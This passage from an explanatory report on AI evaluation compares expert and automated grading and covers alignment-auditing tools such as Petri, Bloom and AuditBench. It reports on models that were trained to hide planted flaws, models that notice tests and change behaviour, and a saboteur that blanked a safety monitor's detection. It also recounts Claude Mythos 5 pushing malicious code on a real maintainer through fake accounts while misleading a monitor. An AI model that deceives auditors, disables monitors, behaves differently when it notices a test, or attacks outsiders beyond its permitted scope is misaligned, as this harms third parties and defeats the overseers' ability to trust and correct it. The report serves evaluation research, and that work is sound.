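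This is some of the most direct evidence that a shortage of people limits human testing and leaves labs more dependent on automated tests. But the post also encourages people to apply for jobs at Active Site, so its author had a reason to emphasise the shortage. The scarcest skill was running a large study, which an experienced manager of medical trials might be able to do without knowing much about AI or virology.

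More staff would not have solved the timing problem. The post says that AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the automated tests are still informative, and relying on those tests in between. That would work only if a lab can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

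### What labs still ask expert biologists to judge

Models now outscore experts on question sets, so labs can no longer count on a low score to show that a model is safe. They have gone back to experts to judge the harder question of whether a model could help a skilled team create something new.

Anthropic used expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests to assess the biological risk of Claude Mythos Preview. The *Claude Mythos Preview* section of the online notes reports that the experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help, and none gave it the highest rating. They thought it saved them time but proposed overcomplicated plans and was bad at judging what was feasible. Anthropic called its decision on the later Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had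 no safeguards.

MCNAIR assessed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of Anthropic's case still rested on testers who had judged the model's strategy, ideas or technical guidance lacking. The newest automated test for this level of danger that MCNAIR knew of had appeared in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas in a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI didn't publish the details because they could help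 an attacker, so outsiders have to rely on the two experts' judgment.

Experts also read the content of responses that automated tests can only count. During SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the model. They found that it sometimes refused a dangerous request and then supplied much of the answer as a "safer" alternative, which a program that counted each refusal as safe would have missed. The same thing happened in the automated tests, where the model refused in every run of one task but still earned points.

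Those 22 hours are less than three working days for one person. An organisation that already employs such biologists can run this kind of check for every major release, even if it could never afford a laboratory trial for each one.

Some researchers are trying to turn experts' judgment into a test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked models what to do next. Graders compared each answer with 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so some of the low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement.

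In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. The company argued that older tests rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that biologists deal with every day.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

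Software tasks seem to need specialist graders least, because a program can run the code and check the result. METR has twice compared such checks with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

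METR staff didn't maintain those projects, so they may have been stricter or more lenient than the people who did. In a larger comparison, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 submissions from five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code they were reviewing.

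The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so, like physicians, they don't always agree about what is good enough. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their rate of passing the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed. The opposite mistake was rare. METR had maintainers review failed submissions for 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

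Tests pass too many submissions because they check only what their author thought to check. A submission might fix the reported error but not a closely related one, or break a part of the program that the tests don't cover. It might work but be too badly written to change safely later. The maintainers rejected submissions for all of these reasons.

The models had only one attempt at each task, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thought better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

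Labs use the same kind of scoring to test whether a model can break into a computer system or do AI research, but METR's results apply differently to each. An attacker doesn't care whether code is tidy, so a maintainer's objections to style don't indicate how dangerous the model is. But it matters a great deal whether the code works outside the test. GPT-6 Astra's first attack on a browser, for example, worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. In AI research, untidy code is a weakness, because a model working alone for weeks would have to build on its own earlier work.

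Overestimating a dangerous ability is usually a safer mistake than missing it, since the lab may only add safeguards it didn't need.

### When models know more than their examiners

The table compares the three fields.

| | Medicine | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the answer? | Rarely | Yes, for set questions and completed experiments | Yes, for whether code does what the tests specify |
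| Can a rubric hold the expert's knowledge? | Much of it, though physicians often disagree | Much of it for known procedures, less for choosing experiments or judging feasibility | Partly; maintainers also differ |
| Do models outperform the experts? | Not always | Yes, on question sets | Not in METR's comparisons, which used 2025 models |

Medicine and biology don't fit the prediction that labs automate most where experts are scarcest. Physicians are plentiful, yet a model uses their rubrics to grade open-ended answers. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to judge GPT-6.2 Astra in person, even though such experts are very rare. OpenAI may well have wanted to automate that judgment too, but it would first have needed a reliable way to tell a dangerous new idea from a useless one.

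Writing reusable questions becomes harder as models improve. When a model disagrees with the answer key, it may be wrong or it may have found a mistake, and experts who score 22% on the same questions are poorly placed to tell which. In medicine, though, experts can still show what a better answer looks like, because physicians in *MedRealMM* who had time to deliberate wrote better answers than the strongest model.

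One solution is to check a model's answers against experimental results, which OpenAI had already tried with GPT-6 Astra. Turner reports that for GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. Somebody still has to do the experiments, and 21 results make a very small test. The method is also limited in the area that worries labs most, because no responsible laboratory would build a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works. An expert's opinion is the only way to grade such a design.

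## Automated audits tested on models with known flaws

If an audit of a model's general conduct finds no deception, researchers can't tell whether the model is honest or the audit missed something. They can check whether an audit misses flaws by running it on a model they have trained to have a specific one. These tests are the best evidence of how much an automated audit can do without an expert, though they depend on the target model behaving as it would in real use.

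### How Petri and Bloom work

A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, a few sentences from a researcher describing a situation to test. The auditor model makes a plan and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its job. It then simulates everything the target deals with, such as Alex's colleagues in the blackmail test, and can rewind the conversation if the target refuses. It can also prefill a reply by writing the first words and having the target continue. A grader then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other faults, and researchers read the most worrying ones. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a current version with more than 170 seed instructions.

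An automated audit can go wrong in several ways before the grader sees a transcript. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditor models, when asked to play users planning a catastrophe, either refuse or fail to get the target to do harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. Models can also notice prefills, which are text inserted into a conversation as if the model had written it. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of prefills that went against its preferences and raised no false alarms. Simulated users are also less varied than real ones. When UK AISI studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, the people's questions were far more diverse than machine-written ones.

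Bloom starts with a behaviour instead of a situation. One model describes the behaviour and how it might appear, and a second invents scenarios that could provoke it. A third plays them out with the target model, and a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Researchers might use Petri to discover that a model sometimes flatters users, and then use Bloom to measure how often.

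### What a rank correlation misses

The 40 transcripts behind Bloom's 0.86 correlation with human scores covered 12 behaviours, according to Gupta and colleagues. The second-best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of scores. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of transcripts and d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks. Suppose a person and a grader score the same five transcripts.

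| | A | B | C | D | E | Elicitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 40% |
| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0% |

The person and the grader rank the transcripts in the same order, so every d is 0 and the correlation is a perfect 1. But the person detects the behaviour in two of the five transcripts, while the grader detects it in none. Gupta and colleagues partly checked for this kind of disagreement by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high categories.

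Forty transcripts are also too few to check each behaviour separately, with only three or four for each. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.86 in a sample this small is consistent with a true value between about 0.74 and 0.93. The researchers chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than transcripts from a normal audit, where most scores may be low.

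Above all, the correlation tests only the grader. If the auditor never gets the target to misbehave, the person and the grader will both give low scores and agree. Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become increasingly excitable during a conversation. With most auditors, it scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model, but with GPT-5 as the auditor, the gap was 1 point.

Anthropic gave no comparable figure for Petri's grader when it announced the tool. A UK AISI study shows why people still need to check a grader's verdicts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. The grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms.

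### Agents and human teams on the same model

Before Anthropic automated its audits, its researchers ran an auditing game with human teams. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this goal when asked. Three of the four teams worked out what the goal was.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent played the same game in 2025. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

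The human teams did better, but four teams are too few to say by how much. Their results are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. If each team had a 42% chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed about a fifth of the time. A single agent, which succeeded 13% of the time, was almost certainly worse than the teams.

Running more agents only partly helps. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it 75% of the time. But the other reports would contain plausible wrong answers, and somebody would have to recognise the right one.

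Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Bloom did about as well on a similar task, separating nine of ten altered models from ordinary ones. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. Anthropic's third agent had the clearly harder task of looking for any worrying behaviour, without being told which. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

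### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set of flawed models for *AuditBench*. They started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours to train into it, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned a behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour.

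Many of the models revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide the behaviours. They either trained a model on example answers that did not reveal its behaviour, or did that and also trained it against its earlier admissions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a grader counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

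| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

Steering towards honesty means changing the target's internal activity while it answers. It often made the target claim faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which can reveal things it has learned to keep from users. This worked well only when a second model wrote a wide range of openings. When the agent had to write its own, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

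Petri's transcripts helped the agent recognise some flaws but made it worse at recognising others. With the transcripts, 41 of 64 runs recognised a model that deferred to mistaken users, up from 17. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Agents with the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often and tended to follow the leads in them. The researchers used Petri's standard seed instructions, which focus on dramatic situations such as sabotage, so instructions written for these models might have worked better.

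The agents missed some flaws even when they had the evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that reads internal activity found features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. An experienced evaluation researcher might have made the connection, although no human team audited these 56 models.

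The training method affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that develops a flaw without being deliberately trained to have it.

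The scoring was also generous. In a real audit, a list of ten suspicions would contain at least nine false leads if the model had one flaw. And because all 56 models were flawed, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

### Why people can't run these experiments

In its 2025 work on auditing agents, Anthropic came closer to arguing that evaluators are in short supply than in any of its other explanations for automating. It said that human audits take so much researcher time that people without help may be unable to keep up, and that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results is "near-impossible".

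This supports the shortage explanation, but the second point applies to research on auditing methods, not to audits of new models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 investigations. A person who has learned a model's secret can't look for it again, so even if each auditor could investigate one model for each of the 14 behaviours, the study would have needed 832 auditors, far more than the field has. Even a lab with plenty of auditors would have used software.

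### One researcher and an automated auditor

Anthropic tested its actual release procedure in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An in-house version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

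He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

On its own, the automated auditor clearly exposed only one of the three. Its grader detected the sabotage in nearly all of the relevant transcripts, but its overall report omitted the evidence against the other two models. Their average scores were also no higher than those of the harmless models. A few high scores barely raise an average; if ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. Bowman found the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the highest scores, including the highest scores for bizarre behaviour.

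An auditor could fix part of this problem by reporting the worst transcripts as well as the averages. The harmless models also made the test harder, because they misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. The scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with a normal Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Auditing the five models took only two hours of one person's time. If that were typical, a lab would need only a few people like Bowman, though they would be essential. But the sabotaging models acted openly, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. A model that introduced small, deniable errors would take much longer to catch.

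### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways researchers can interpret. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of general training might not leave such traces. The auditor in these tests also usually knows that there is a flaw to find, and keeps looking.

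In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find. The *AuditBench* models were specifically trained to resist the questions an auditor would ask, whereas a model with a natural flaw may not hide it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found a natural oddity in Claude 4, a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state.

Researchers can adjust how well a model hides its flaw, but they can't tell which setting is realistic. The success rates are therefore most useful for comparing methods. A 58% success rate on *AuditBench* doesn't mean an audit would catch 58% of the flaws in the next Claude or GPT model. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, so better auditors may have raised the rates since.

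### Models that recognise a test

None of the three saboteurs had learned to behave well whenever it noticed a test. A model that had learned this could pass every audit described above and still misbehave in use, which makes evaluation awareness the most serious threat to automated audits. It is already disrupting them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

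The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study by the training programme MATS and Apollo Research, in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use but tended to overestimate the chance of a test.

Souly and colleagues separate two causes of a model's suspicion. The environment may look fake, with oddly convenient tools or users who don't write like real people. The task itself may also seem suspicious, since few real users ask an AI to help replace itself with a more obedient model. Better simulation can fix only the first problem.

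The researchers copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code and had their auditor recreate ordinary tasks from UK AISI's work. When models had to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognize a test when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of these cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

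UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Souly and colleagues caution that their test couldn't rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

### Attempts to make audits more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, and the filter accounted for more of the reduction than the rewriting.

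In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code to copy. They measured realism by showing a model an audit transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. The realism win rate is how often the model mistakes the audit for the real transcript, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

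*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which the target model critiques each of the auditor's drafts and picks the most realistic one.

| Method | Effect on realism | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | Evaluation awareness down 47.3% in Claude models | Similar misconduct, but fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested |
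| Real prompts, tools and code | Win rate up from 4.6% to 32.8% | No significant change in cheating on code |
| Target as critic | Win rate about tripled for three of four models, but stayed below 50% | Slightly worse for two Claude models, slightly better for GPT-5.5 |

More realistic audits have so far not revealed much worse behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, since they should have if models were behaving well only because they had spotted the test. But all of these audits were still distinguishable from real use, and a model that waits until it is nearly certain it is not being tested would not have changed its behaviour yet.

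Greater realism can also weaken the test. When Anthropic read the Petri 2.0 transcripts, it found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because the auditor had buried it among routine messages. In Kissane and colleagues' most dramatic scenario, where a model could prevent its own shutdown, using real tools and code left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and code raised it only to 19.3%.

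Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. If a model becomes more careful whenever something looks dangerous, it may do the same in real use, and its good behaviour in an audit would be a fair guide to how it behaves there. Auditors usually can't tell whether this is why a model behaved well.

### How much the auditor's instructions matter

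Small choices in setting up an audit can matter more than realism. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with four pairings of auditor and target, usually 20 times per setup. They scored reward hacking, here cheating on impossible programming tasks, from 1 to 10.

Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, when the auditor was given records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Giving it only the benchmark's abstract, a short paragraph that explains how to set a task with no honest solution, produced most of the same rise.

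The targets were the same throughout, so a lab could have reported a score of 1.7 or 6.1 for the same model. The researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, and the rise disappeared when they described reward hacking to the auditor differently.

Scores fell when the auditor was given a real codebase, which seems to conflict with Kissane and colleagues' finding that realism made no significant difference to cheating. Slater and colleagues repeated the test with Kissane's own library of materials, and scores again fell in three of four pairings. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Scores may have fallen because the targets behaved better in a more realistic setting, or because the auditor stuck to the code it was given and created weaker temptations. Somebody would have to read the transcripts to find out,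 and then decide which setup was the fairer test.

### Who the model thinks is asking

The models in Transluce's August 2026 study responded to a subtler cue, the user's identity. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 supposed users, in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. Claude then did the same tasks for each user. It predicted its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled possibly harmful requests.

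Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with famous AI people than with ordinary users. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence was 5.0 percentage points lower. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely to when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

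The researchers then tested Askell's name on 24 models from several companies, and 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant in 16. Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its written reasoning, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, though their behaviour still changed. The rate at which a model mentions a test or a user is therefore only a minimum estimate of how often it notices one. This also weakens the Petri 2.0 result, which relied on models' statements.

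None of these changes was dangerous, and most were too small to alter an audit's conclusion. They matter because most audits use invented people and companies, and would miss a model that behaved differently only with particular real ones.

Human auditors face the same problem. They write more naturally than an auditor model and can use real tools, but a chance to sabotage safety research is just as suspicious when a person sets it up. Human auditors may also be easier to identify. Claude Code gives the model the email address of anyone logged into an Anthropic account, and invented users with AI employers changed the model's behavior in the same direction as famous users did, though by less. An evaluator from METR who logs in with a work address might therefore see a slightly more cautious model than the public does. Using an ordinary address would help, as long as nothing else in the files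 identified the evaluator.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, concludes that tests can't be trusted on their own. He told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce is less convinced by having people review random samples of real use, because "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

Both are partly right, and the better method depends on the risk. Sampling real use avoids most artificial settings and shows what a model does now. But if a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, an auditor would need to read about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a minute each, that would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, so a lab would have to give most of it to a model grader, which would introduce errors. Sampling also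 can't show how a model would respond to an opportunity no user has yet given it, so the harm may happen before an auditor can see the behavior.

Some researchers combine the two approaches by replaying the start of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next response. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites work in which models tested this way showed signs of evaluation awareness about as rarely as in real traffic. A lab can do this before release, which answers part of Steinhardt's objection. But the lab can't replay a situation that has never happened, such as a model's first real chance to sabotage the training of its successor.

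## Failures that automated evaluation missed or caught

Real failures show how evaluation methods perform in situations their designers didn't choose. They also show who made the decision, which matters because a company can make a bad decision despite having good evidence.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of check.

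Offline evaluations used fixed datasets to measure skills such as coding and mathematics, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check".

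The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That seems right, but A/B tests record the preferences of real people, so OpenAI trusted many untrained users, as well as automated evaluations, over a few skilled people.

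The A/B tests also shared a weakness with the training, since both relied on the same kind of user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and further ratings will make the training look successful. A separate test for sycophancy, graded by a person or a model, could have exposed the problem.

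OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on human testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and add automated sycophancy tests to its release process.

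A shortage of evaluators doesn't explain this failure. OpenAI had skilled testers, and some of them noticed that something was wrong. More testers might have produced a clearer warning, but OpenAI also had to decide what to do when testers and metrics disagreed. That decision is harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose testers have vague misgivings about ten updates, two of which are harmful. Blocking all ten would also block eight good ones. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers' earlier misgivings had proved justified.

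### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In a July 2026 hacking exercise, UK AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs.

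In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then tried to reach its target through an open-source project maintained by a real developer with no connection to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that another developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but Mythos 5 tried to reassure the reviewers and add it again. The maintainer refused the code, according to a statement from the institute quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

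The people who stopped the attack were therefore outsiders who didn't know they were part of a test. UK AISI learned of it separately, on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI says its staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. XenoSpectrum dates the conduct to 25–28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for days. The exercise was designed to measure hacking ability, and a score for retrieving the data would not have shown whom the model had attacked in the process.

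The institute's staff helped create the conditions for the attack. Besides the open internet connection and the disabled filters, the instructions in some versions of the exercise mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten runs with these instructions. The institute told The Record that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, but that it had not anticipated conduct this severe. UK AISI has some of the field's most experienced evaluators, so expertise alone evidently doesn't prevent such surprises.

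### What Anthropic's earlier audits had shown

Anthropic's audits had found milder versions of this conduct but did not show how serious it could become. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low. The company's system cards had described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, recklessly searching for users' credentials. They had also described Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, justifying price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical.

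Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains the clearest admission of a missed failure. It covers four of the company's own incidents, not UK AISI's. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a hacking exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The admission almost certainly applies to the UK AISI incident too, because that incident involved the same model and similar conduct.

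Anthropic also identified the gap in its tests, which had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. An auditor model could have run such a scenario if somebody had thought to ask for it. The company has since added one to its pre-release tests, along with other tests for the same kinds of conduct.

### Replaying the incident

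In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's version of Petri to replay the attack without internet access. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the rules.

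After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 often gave the correct answer and then acted against it, so a fixed set of questions about right and wrong would have made it look safe. Six of the seven models in the replay showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

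Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the attack was an isolated event. They generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
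| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might attack if the task were easier. The score alone doesn't show this difference. The figure for Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

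Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, but UK AISI can't rule out evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's own simulated hacking exercise, which was based on its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. UK AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. The tests used different scenarios and definitions of failure, so their results needn't agree, but if a lab had only one of them, its impression of Mythos 5.1 would have depended heavily on which one.

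Both investigations concluded that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. For example, it often treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the software-library incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. The company's newer live monitors reliably caught the conduct.

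People had made much the same mistake. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It withdrew this interpretation after a fuller investigation that included rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually kept attacking even when the changes made a simulation less plausible, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Additional expert readers might have been more sceptical in July, but the reruns provided evidence that reading alone could not.

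### How cheating distorted METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol

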